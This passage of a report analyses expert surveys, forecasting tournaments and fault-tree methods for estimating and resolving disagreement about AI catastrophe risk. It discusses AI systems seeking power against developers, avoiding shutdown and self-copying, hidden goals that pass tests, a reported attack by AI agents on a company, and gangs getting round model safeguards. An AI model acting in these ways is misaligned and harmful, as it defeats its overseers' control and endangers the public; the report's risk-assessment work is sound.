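The 3% is the share of people who put existential risk first, while AI Impacts' 5% is an estimate of the probability that AI will eventually cause extinction, so both figures could describe the same people. A researcher who thinks the chance of extinction is 5%, but is certain that AI already spreads misinformation, may well name misinformation as her greatest worry. The 3% therefore does not show that the other 97% dismiss existential risk.

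The categories are also ambiguous. Another 4% of answers concerned alignment and control, and some of those respondents may have had AI takeover in mind. If nobody was in both groups, the total would be about 7%. "Malicious use" could include anything from an engineered pandemic to a phishing email. The researchers defined "misuse" as incorrect or inappropriate use, but their sample answer for it describes a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds like malicious use.

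The more reliable finding is that no single worry dominates, since even the most common category accounted for only about one answer in ten. This spread also helps explain why the critics of AI Impacts object to averaging researchers' opinions into one number. But the answers are now more than two years old, and the models respondents knew were much less capable than today's.

### How the Delphi study worked

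The fullest comparison of AI risks so far is the Delphi study that Saeri and colleagues published in June 2026. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. To qualify, a person needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. The team invited people from its own database, asked participants to suggest colleagues, approached professional networks and let experts nominate themselves.

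In the first of three rounds, in September 2025, the experts gave their initial ratings and could explain them in writing. In October and again in November, they saw how everyone had answered, along with anonymous comments, and could revise their ratings. Of the experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. The team pre-filled the later rounds with each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but may also have encouraged some to leave their ratings unchanged.

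The experts considered the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. They rated severity only for the risks they said they knew about. The number of experts who said they knew about a risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency in AI systems.

A scale with five levels defined severity across ten kinds of harm. The table shows three of them.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
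|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None or minor violations |
| Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

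For each risk, experts divided 100 points among the five levels according to how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", in which nobody takes further measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts.

### Which risks came out worst

Saeri and colleagues ranked the risks by mean severity, scoring negligible as 1 and catastrophic as 5. "Dangerous capabilities" in the table means abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or an accident. "Competitive dynamics" means races that lead developers or states to release unsafe systems.

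| Risk | Experts claiming knowledge | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
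| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

The order within the top five means very little, because the mean scores differ by at most 0.05. Mean severity can also hide the chance of catastrophe, which matters most here. If experts give one risk a 50% chance of substantial harm, 40% of severe harm and 10% of catastrophe, its mean is 3.6. A risk given 20% at every level has a mean of only 3.0, although it is twice as likely to be catastrophic. Similarly, misaligned AI did not make the top five, although the panel put its chance of catastrophe at about 17%, higher than for false information.

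Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With pragmatic mitigations, all 24 stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation.

The largest reductions, about ten percentage points each, were for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, which were among the most likely catastrophes. This could mean mitigation works well on these risks, which would raise their priority. But a risk that starts at 20% has further to fall than one that starts at 10%, and Saeri and colleagues say their study design can't separate the two explanations. They also described the mitigations only briefly, so some experts may have pictured strict licensing and others a few voluntary audits.

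MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's project page, draws policy conclusions from these results, including stronger controls, enforceable rules and international coordination. These measures may be sensible, but the experts did not assess which would work or what they would cost. The study therefore provides much more evidence about how serious people think the risks are than about what to do.

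### Where the panel agreed

A Delphi study usually has a rule for deciding when the experts agree. In this one, at least 90% of ratings had to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale. More than 60% also had to fall exactly on the median, according to the paper's methods section, although a supplement gives the figure as more than 50%.

The second condition matters because answers can meet the first even when experts disagree considerably. If 30 of 100 experts choose 3, 40 choose 4 and 30 choose 5, all of them are within one point of the median of 4. Their answers would meet the first condition, even though they disagree about whether something is moderate or extreme. They would fail the second because only 40 experts chose the median itself.

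Saeri and colleagues applied this rule to ratings of how vulnerable different groups and industries are to each risk, and how responsible each group is for addressing it. Agreement was most common at the extremes. The panel reached consensus in 81% of cases where a group's median rating was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% of those where it was "moderately vulnerable". The 81% figure is impressive because only two ratings (4 and 5) fall within one point of a median of 5, whereas three (2, 3 and 4) fall within one point of a median of 3.

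The study found consensus on many questions about who is exposed and who should act. It did not establish consensus on which risks are worst, because it did not apply its consensus rule to severity, where the experts had given probabilities for five levels instead of a single rating. The paper reports that experts differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe.

The intervals in the table describe uncertainty about the panel's average. Individual experts' estimates varied much more. If all 120 people who claimed knowledge of dangerous capabilities rated that risk, the width of the interval implies a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points ((26.4 − 16.9)/3.92 × √120). That is larger than the average of 21.5%, so many experts must have given far lower figures while a minority gave very high ones. Written comments on misaligned AI were similarly divided. Some experts thought that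 current kinds of AI could not have goals of their own, and others thought that harm was unlikely but could quickly become catastrophic.

Another question showed how widely priorities varied. The team asked the experts which of the 24 risks, up to a maximum of three, they were most concerned would cause harm in the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have received 12.5% (3/24), so weapons and cyberattacks got only about twice as many votes as expected by chance.

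Real disagreement explains part of the split, but overlapping categories also divided the vote. An expert worried about AI-designed pathogens could choose "weapons and cyberattacks", "dangerous capabilities" or both. The first received 26.8% and the second 21.6%, so the share who chose at least one was between 26.8% and 48.4%. If the two had been a single category, the panel might have looked considerably more united.

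The ranking by concern also differed from the ranking by severity. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth for concern but twentieth for severity. Everyone answered the question about concerns, while only people who claimed relevant knowledge rated severity. The question about concerns also covered harm in general, so an expert could sensibly choose a common harm over a catastrophic one.

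### How far to trust the percentages

The headline figure spread in a simpler form than in the paper. In the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), Michael Noetel, one of the study's leaders, said that experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI in the next five years. Neil Thompson of MIT added that mature industries such as nuclear power would treat risks of that size as intolerable. The paper makes a similar comparison but also warns that the percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across the 10% threshold.

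"Catastrophic" also covers very different events. A loss of $100 billion counts as much as a million deaths, or $100,000 per death, which is far less than rich countries usually spend to save a life. A harm that cost $20 billion a year would reach the financial threshold in five years without any single disaster. For some risks, the figure may therefore mostly reflect financial losses.

The answer format may have pushed the percentages up. People dividing points among options often drift towards equal shares, and an expert who had no idea about a risk and gave each level the same number of points would put 20% on catastrophe. The two highest figures in the study are 21.5% and 21%. The estimated chance of catastrophe from exposure to toxic content was above 5% even with mitigations in place, although one expert wrote that toxic content alone was unlikely to cause a catastrophe within five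 years. The format doesn't explain why some risks scored higher than others, so the comparison between risks is probably more reliable than the percentages.

Adding the percentages together would not give the overall chance of a catastrophe either. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing one, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if the risks were independent, but only 10% if all 18 were different names for the same event. The actual figure depends on how much the categories overlap, which the panel did not estimate. Competitive dynamics and governance failure, for instance, are mainly reasons why other disasters might happen. If a company rushed out an unsafe model and criminals used it to shut down power grids, that event could count under both of these categories, and also under dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks.

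Broad categories also combine separate threat models, so the survey comes closer to ranking categories than threat models. "Weapons and cyberattacks", for example, includes both a state building autonomous weapons and a lone attacker using a commercial chatbot. Saeri and colleagues accepted such broad categories to keep the survey manageable, since the experts already had to rate 24 risks in several ways.

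Self-selection probably raised the estimates too. Experts who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than those who don't, and they rated the subjects they had chosen to work on. The clearest example is environmental harm, which only 34 people claimed to know about, the fewest for any risk. With mitigations, they put it at 12%, level with weapons and cyberattacks. Among those who gave a region, 79% were from Europe or North America. Only nine panellists said they worked for a leading AI company.

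The panel also overlaps with other sources of evidence. Many panellists are among the paper's 188 authors, who include Chin and Malcolm Murray of SaferAI. Murray was one of the researchers who scored the companies' safety frameworks. Agreement between this study and its authors' other work is therefore weaker support than agreement between studies by unconnected researchers.

Forecasting tournaments, which also include people with good prediction records, have produced far lower figures. Saeri and colleagues give a range of 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030. Those forecasts used a threshold of about 800 million deaths, compared with one million in the Delphi study, and did not count a large financial loss as equivalent, so both sets of figures could be right. The different definitions make it impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from who answered, though specialists tend to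 give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

The paper also describes its results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", a loose standard that would treat 2% and 20% as consistent. The forecast it cites concerned 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss, and that death threshold is a thousand times lower than the panel's.

The Delphi study only covered harm up to 2030, which lowers the scores of slower threats. Half of the safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 thought there would not be a 50% chance of AI that could do most jobs until 2033 or later. If gradual disempowerment or AI takeover depends on such systems, much of the danger would come after 2030. A low score for a slow threat in this study is therefore poor evidence that it deserves little attention now.

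The study is most useful for finding risks that rank highly on more than one measure. Weapons and cyberattacks led the panel's list of concerns and had one of the two highest chances of catastrophe, and most of the companies' frameworks already cover them. Power centralisation also ranked near the top on both measures. The safety leaders wanted more work on takeovers by people, a narrower version of the same concern, yet none of the four developers lists it as a separate threat. These surveys share some biases, so they aren't conclusive, but they make that omission harder to defend as a reflection of expert opinion.

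More rounds of the same survey might not bring experts much closer to agreement on how likely the worst outcomes are. Some risks, such as cybercrime, have a record that people can start from. Misaligned AI and dangerous capabilities have no comparable history, and the paper reports more disagreement about them. For disputes that a Delphi study can expose but not resolve, Saeri and colleagues suggest adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

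## Why experts still disagree after exchanging arguments

Researchers have already tried adversarial collaboration on AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 22 people with opposing views spent two months in 2023 looking for the source of their disagreement. Both sides learned to state each other's arguments well, but their views were almost as far apart at the end as at the start.

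### The 2022 tournament

The organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), study how people make predictions and how to improve them. They had first brought the two sides together a year earlier, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants. Some were experts on particular threats, including AI, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods.

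Participants deliberated in four stages. The rules rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, participants competed in teams for money, and the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill to produce shared estimates.

AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed after exchanging arguments. The median AI expert then gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%.

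One way to choose between the two groups is to check whose forecasts have since proved more accurate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the organisers scored the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers. Experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI benchmarks, the experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

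That favours the experts on AI progress, but four benchmarks are a small sample and none of them measures harm. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that assumes nothing changes. People's accuracy had almost no correlation with their views of long-term risk, so an outsider can't use the scores to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to believe.

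### Two months of adversarial collaboration

Critics of the tournament suspected that its participants had spent too little time on AI, or that many had never heard a good case for worrying about it. FRI designed the 2023 study partly to test this. It recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts), who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. It also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. It expected this group to put the chance above 10%.

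FRI paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk, and most sceptics also questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The rest of the debate took place on a private forum.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
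|---|---|---|
| Median hours worked | 80 | 31 |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean estimate at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean estimate at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI risk. GPT-4 had just come out, and these three might have lowered their estimates even without talking to a sceptic. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another only corrected a typing error.

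Ignorance of the arguments seems a poor explanation for a gap of 20 percentage points, although some participants complained that the other side misunderstood them. In a survey at the end, each side listed the best arguments for both positions, and the lists largely matched, though people may be able to summarise an argument without understanding it deeply. Field's survey had linked scepticism to unfamiliarity with safety research, but these sceptics had studied that research for weeks and their median hardly moved.

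Other adversarial collaborations have also often ended without a clear change of mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked researchers who had taken part in such projects whether anyone had changed their mind. About 34% reported a change and 24% reported none, while 41% said it was complicated, often because both theories had become more precise. FRI chose participants because they strongly disagreed, so its study can't show how researchers with moderate estimates would respond to the same discussions.

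### What would change their minds

Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them events that might happen by 2030. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour. For each question, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely they would consider existential catastrophe if the answer turned out to be yes.

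Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated how much uncertainty each answer would remove. Their figures correspond to a standard measure of uncertainty about a probability p, which is zero when someone is certain and highest at 50%:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

If a "yes" has probability c, and would move the person's estimate from p to a, while a "no" would move it to b, the share of uncertainty that the answer removes is

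1 − [c × H(a) + (1 − c) × H(b)] / H(p).

A participant might put the risk at 25% and give a crux a 20% chance of a "yes". A "yes" would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. The answer would remove about 5% of her uncertainty. The median concerned participant's best question removed about as much, and the median sceptic's best question removed nearly 10%.

Some popular topics had an informativeness score of zero for the median person on both sides, including whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the US government would require testing before deployment. The most informative question for each group was whether its own experts would change their estimates. For the concerned group as a whole, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. For the sceptics, it was whether the median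 superforecaster would come to put the risk of extinction at 5% or more.

A second measure ranked questions by how much their answers would bring pairs of opponents closer together. The best question was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can make effective plans to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid shutdown when operating outside a test.

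For one typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael, it worked as follows. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. After a "yes", Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, so the gap would grow to about 30.3. After a "no", Yael would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19.2. Their combined estimate of the chance of a "yes" was 22%, which makes the expected gap

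0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points.

That gap is about one point smaller than before. On Rosenberg and colleagues' own logarithmic measure, the reduction is 5.35%. No single question explained most of the gap, and the question about dangerous abilities would narrow it only if those abilities failed to appear. Some questions would widen it. For example, if the five alignment researchers did not become less worried, many concerned participants would raise their estimates, while most sceptics would not change theirs.

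Experts still disagree partly because anyone with a very low estimate of the risk must, to be consistent, think they are unlikely to raise it much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, for example, can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of moving to 1% later, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

As worded, the METR question cannot resolve to "no" before the end of 2030, but it could resolve to "yes" sooner. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 is relevant but does not settle the question, which requires an evaluator's conclusion about all three abilities, and breaking into a company is not one of them. By their own estimates, Yael and Blake would disagree more after an early "yes".

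Experts and superforecasters now differ less on timing than they did on risk in 2023. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The respondents and the question differed from those in the 2023 study, so these figures don't show that anyone in that study changed their mind. The figures also may not matter much to the dispute, because in 2023 both sides already gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100.

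### What podcast guests disagree about

Few researchers can spare two months for a study like FRI's. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) tries to find the sources of disagreement without the participants' help, using interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. The first version appeared in December 2025, and the September 2026 revision covers episodes up to March 2026.

They had language models break each guest's remarks into conclusions and the premises behind them. A premise could be a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement. Two models did each task separately and a third combined their answers. The models then compared every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one to find pairs of premises that could not both be true. They set aside any conflict that would disappear if a more basic one were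 resolved.

Yann LeCun, for instance, told Fridman that the catastrophic risks are manageable, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy said that permanent control of superintelligence is effectively impossible. Both treated extinction as unacceptable, but they differed on whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up, and whether "good" AI systems could contain the damage from a failure.

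The table shows the results for the existential risk debate. If people disagreed about every kind of premise equally often, the two columns would match.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of basic disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Causal claims and forecasts made up about two thirds of the disagreements. The debate over jobs was similar, with forecasts alone accounting for nearly half. In the debate over AI companions, guests seemed to disagree more about values and what counts as a human relationship, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

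Koçak and colleagues tried to address the objection that people leave their values unsaid by having their models fill in missing premises, including 42.5% of the value judgements. This helps, but it could also hide a conflict. If a model supplies a bland premise such as "human extinction is bad" for both speakers, they will appear to share a value that neither expressed. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but that check covered only the extraction of arguments, not the separate task of judging where two arguments conflict.

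Koçak and colleagues also cite FRI's study as independent evidence that moral conflict isn't the main problem. This evidence is weaker than it looks because FRI asked for probabilities, and two people can give the same probability while disagreeing about how much the outcome matters.

The models compared optimists only with pessimists, so they never compared the arguments of a guest who fears sudden takeover with those of one who fears gradual disempowerment. This is the larger limit for anyone interested in threat models, because the findings explain why people disagree about whether AI is an existential danger better than why worried people disagree about how a catastrophe would happen.

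### Obstacles that discussion can remove

Differing definitions are the easiest obstacle to remove. In FRI's study, an existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future with billions of people living comfortably under permanent AI control would not have counted. One concerned participant lowered their estimate because they had shifted some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, although they had not become more confident that people would stay in charge.

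Asking about several outcomes helps to show when a disagreement comes partly from definitions. When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median forecast was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics. That is a ratio of 32, compared with more than 160 for existential catastrophe at the end of the study. The definition of existential catastrophe had accounted for some of the difference, but a large disagreement remained. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a later survey that asked experts, superforecasters and the public alike about the death of more than 10% of the world's population, so the three groups' answers are directly comparable.

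People may also mean different things by a probability. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this in *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* with a die that has a star on one side and three hidden sides that might also have stars. One person might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/6, which the known evidence supports, and another at 4/6, which the evidence can't exclude. CSET suggests reporting both figures, because most of the uncertainty about AI comes from ignorance rather than randomness. Two researchers whose ranges overlapped might discover that they had read the evidence in the same way. Reporting both figures would probably help more in policy discussions than in FRI's study, where the sceptics were practised forecasters.

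### Obstacles that need new evidence

Expectations about the long run are much harder to reconcile. FRI asked when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. FRI also asked about a set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a severe fall in human well-being.

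| Period | Concerned, median | Sceptics, median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these outcomes by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Over a thousand years, the two groups' forecasts were surprisingly close. The median chance of at least one of the bad outcomes was 40% among the concerned participants and 30% among the sceptics. The sceptics thought AI would take much longer to gain power in the physical world, because robots lag behind software, businesses adopt technology slowly, and a few important tasks keep needing people. The concerned participants compared AI to the arrival of humans, which drove many less intelligent species to extinction.

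Most of the disagreement about extinction this century was about AI with the wrong goals. The concerned group put the chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 at 12%, and the sceptics put it at 0.02%, a 600-fold difference. For extinction through human misuse of AI, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%, a difference of about 17-fold. Researchers seeking agreement on likelihood might therefore make faster progress on misuse than on AI takeover.

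Experts can still disagree after exchanging arguments because they may start from different beliefs. A theorem by the economist Robert Aumann shows that rational people must end up with the same estimate if they share the same starting beliefs, know each other's estimates and know that they know them. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of shared starting beliefs is doubtful in practice. It clearly failed in FRI's study, where one side started from how slowly the world usually changes and the other from the history of extinct species. Nobody can check either starting point against past AI catastrophes.

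More discussion of the same comparisons will probably achieve little. The sceptics gave little weight to long theoretical arguments, but said that demonstrations would shift their views. If AI caused two separate disasters with rising death tolls by 2030, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. Researchers should not wait for disasters to resolve the disagreement, so they need safe experiments that both sides accept in advance as evidence. They would also have to agree on what each result would mean. When FRI asked how growth of more than 15% in the world economy in a single year by 2070 would affect the risk, ten participants said it would raise the risk and eight said it would lower it. Each camp included people with both opinions.

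### Obstacles that need new institutions

Some evidence can't be shared freely. A biologist who found that a model had helped novices to make a dangerous pathogen might be unable to publish the most convincing part of her results, because details of which steps the model supplied could help an attacker. OpenAI described the same problem for nuclear risk when it stopped tracking that risk closely. FRI has assembled panels of experts and forecasters on biological risk from language models. Such a panel can publish a probability without revealing dangerous details, but outsiders then have to trust reasoning they can't inspect. It might be more convincing to show the details to vetted people from both sides and publish how far their estimates moved.

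Companies hold another part of the evidence. The best crux in FRI's study depended on what evaluators find, and evaluators can study only the models and records they can access. If METR reported in 2030 that it had found no dangerous abilities, but companies had withheld their strongest models, the concerned participants would have less reason to relax. Anthropic's published risk reports partly address this, but the company still decides what goes into them. An outside body with a right to examine unreleased models would give both sides the same facts to argue about.

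People can also favour a threat model because their careers or income depend on it. A researcher who has built a team around AI takeover would risk her grants, and perhaps her friendships, by deciding that coups matter more. AI companies have a commercial interest in prioritising threats that they can manage with tests and safeguards. There is little direct evidence of how much these incentives affect people's estimates. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers argue as they do, and a guest with shares in an AI company would still defend its products with forecasts and causal claims, so the kind of argument a guest makes doesn't reveal a financial motive.

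FRI's finding that each side would follow its own peers could reflect social pressure or a reasonable trust in people who have judged well before. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second is more likely. Their published report used aliases for participants, which makes it easier to change one's mind in public but doesn't affect who chooses the participants. Open Philanthropy funded the study, and its staff recommended or approved experts for the concerned group. This was a sensible way to find good advocates, but it let a major funder of work on AI risk help decide who would speak for that group. Several funders with different views could share that choice, and could promise in advance to keep supporting researchers who change their minds.

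Disagreement about values may be larger than the podcast analysis suggests. Some critics say attention to extinction distracts from misinformation and lost jobs. Koçak and colleagues compared arguments only within a topic, so they could not detect disputes about which topic deserves more attention. Someone could accept a 5% chance of extinction by 2100 and still want to spend most of the money on people whom AI is harming today, and no experiment would prove them wrong. Those disputes need negotiation, or a fair procedure such as the citizens' assemblies that Cremer and Kemp propose. But such disputes don't always prevent agreement on action. One of FRI's sceptics thought governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance.

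Finally, AI changes faster than researchers can study opinions about it. In 2022, the median superforecaster expected AI to win a mathematical Olympiad gold medal in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. It happened in 2025. FRI's collaboration took place in the spring of 2023, and by the time the report came out the next year, participants had newer models to think about. FRI now runs a standing panel and has begun repeating questions to its members about a year after the first survey. Repeated surveys can show whether people change their minds after a particular event, which a single study can't. The panel would be more useful for choosing between threat models if it asked about takeover, misuse and gradual disempowerment separately each time, and had members write down beforehand which events would change each estimate.

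## Breaking a threat model into steps

The cruxes in FRI's study were mostly events that might happen by 2030, not the steps of one particular catastrophe. Safety engineers start with one disaster, break it into steps and examine each step separately. Two people can do this together even if they disagree about how likely the disaster is.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to the nuclear and aerospace industries. Its first large-scale use was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study's engineers broke a catastrophic reactor failure into smaller events that people could observe, gave each a probability and combined the results. Like those engineers, AI researchers have no past catastrophes to count, but they can sometimes study the steps that would lead to one.

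### Working back from the harm

A fault tree starts with one specific harm, called the top event. The analyst works out what would have to happen for the harm to occur, does the same for each of those conditions, and stops at events that someone could observe or estimate. An AND gate joins conditions that must all hold, and an OR gate joins alternatives, any one of which is enough.

Take an invented case in which a criminal gang uses AI to cut off a region's electricity for weeks. "A cyberattack" would be too vague as a top event, because it would include an attack that takes down a website for an hour. The gang succeeds only if all three of these conditions hold:

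- The gang has an AI model that can find the software flaws it needs. Either it gets round the safeguards on a commercial model, or it downloads a capable model that anyone can copy and run.
- The gang breaks into the grid's control systems.
- The grid's operator can't restore power for weeks. Either there are no spares for the damaged equipment, or the staff no longer know how to restart the grid by hand.

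The analyst can now list the minimal cut sets. Each one is a combination of events that is just enough to cause the harm, so that removing any event from the combination would prevent it. This tree has four:

1. bypassed safeguards, a break-in and no spares;
2. bypassed safeguards, a break-in and no restart by hand;
3. a downloaded model, a break-in and no spares;
4. a downloaded model, a break-in and no restart by hand.

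The break-in appears in all four cut sets, so this attack fails if the gang can't get into the control systems, however easily it can obtain a capable model. Perfect safeguards on commercial models would remove only the first two cut sets. If downloaded models worked just as well, those safeguards would not make the grid safer, even though a developer could truthfully say that nobody could attack the grid with its product.

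A list of cut sets also shows which facts matter, such as whether software can physically damage equipment. The Stuxnet worm, which Chin uses as a historical comparison for AI cyberattacks, reportedly damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant in 2010.

### Working forwards from an event

An event tree starts from a triggering event and follows what happens as each defence works or fails. In the example, the trigger is the break-in. Suppose the staff have a 70% chance of noticing the gang in time. If they don't, backup systems have an 80% chance of limiting the outage to a few hours. If those fail too, the operator has a 75% chance of restoring power within days.

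| What happens after the break-in | Length of outage | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice the gang in time | None | 70% |
| Staff miss the gang, but backup systems work | Hours | 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% |
| Backup systems fail, but the operator restores power | Days | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.75 = 4.5% |
| All three defences fail | Weeks | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 1.5% |

The fault tree covered only the worst outcome. The event tree also includes the near misses, and there would be 19 shorter outages for every one that lasted weeks. Before a weeks-long outage happened, researchers could count the shorter ones to check whether their estimates were roughly right. That makes event trees more useful for threats that begin with small failures than for the sudden takeover MIRI expects, which might give little or no warning.

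Analysts can combine the two directions in a bow tie diagram, with the causes of the harmful event on the left, the event in the middle and its consequences on the right. Preventive controls go on the left and reactive controls on the right. For the blackout, customer screening and better-secured control systems are preventive, while spare equipment and restart drills are reactive. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) include the bow tie among ten techniques taken from industries such as finance, aviation and nuclear power. They like that it is simple and focuses on controls, but they advise companies to use several techniques together.

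### Finding the step people disagree about

Once two researchers agree on the steps in a threat model, they can see which step they disagree about. For example, if they agree that an AI takeover would need three steps, each can estimate the probability of every step given the ones before it, and they can then compare their estimates.

| Step | A | B | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers deploy AI systems that make and follow long-term plans | 0.8 | 0.6 | 8% |
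| Some of these systems seek power against their developers' wishes | 0.5 | 0.4 | 6% |
| People fail to regain control | 0.4 | 0.02 | 85% |
| All three | 16% | 0.48% | |

A's total is about 33 times B's. The steps multiply, so the analyst takes logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition and let each step have its own share of the gap:

ln(0.16/0.0048) = ln(0.8/0.6) + ln(0.5/0.4) + ln(0.4/0.02)

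3.51 ≈ 0.29 + 0.22 + 3.00

The last step accounts for 3.00 of the 3.51, or about 85%. If B accepted only A's figure for the last step, B's total would rise from 0.48% to 9.6%, whereas accepting both of A's other figures instead would raise it only to 0.8%.

Without the steps, A and B might have spent months arguing about whether AI systems will seek power, a question on which they hardly differ. They can now divide the last step further by asking whether people would notice the problem, whether people could switch the systems off, and whether society could manage without them.

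The step that accounts for the largest share of the gap isn't always the best one to study first. Nobody can safely test whether humanity would regain control of a powerful AI, but researchers can run experiments on power-seeking in today's models. A cheap experiment on a step that accounts for 6% of the gap could be more useful than an inconclusive argument about one that accounts for 85%.

### Agreeing on a countermeasure without agreeing on the threat

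Sometimes several pathways need the same step. For example, an AI system with a hidden goal could pass its developer's tests in three different pathways. In one, the goal emerges by accident during training and the AI later takes over. In another, an insider plants a secret loyalty and uses the AI in a coup. In the third, a foreign spy plants instructions to sabotage infrastructure during a war. If better tests halved the chance that the hidden goal goes unnoticed, and nothing else changed, each pathway would be half as likely.

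| Pathway | C, before | C, after | D, before | D, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 8% | 4% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Coup by an insider | 1% | 0.5% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Sabotage by a foreign state | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
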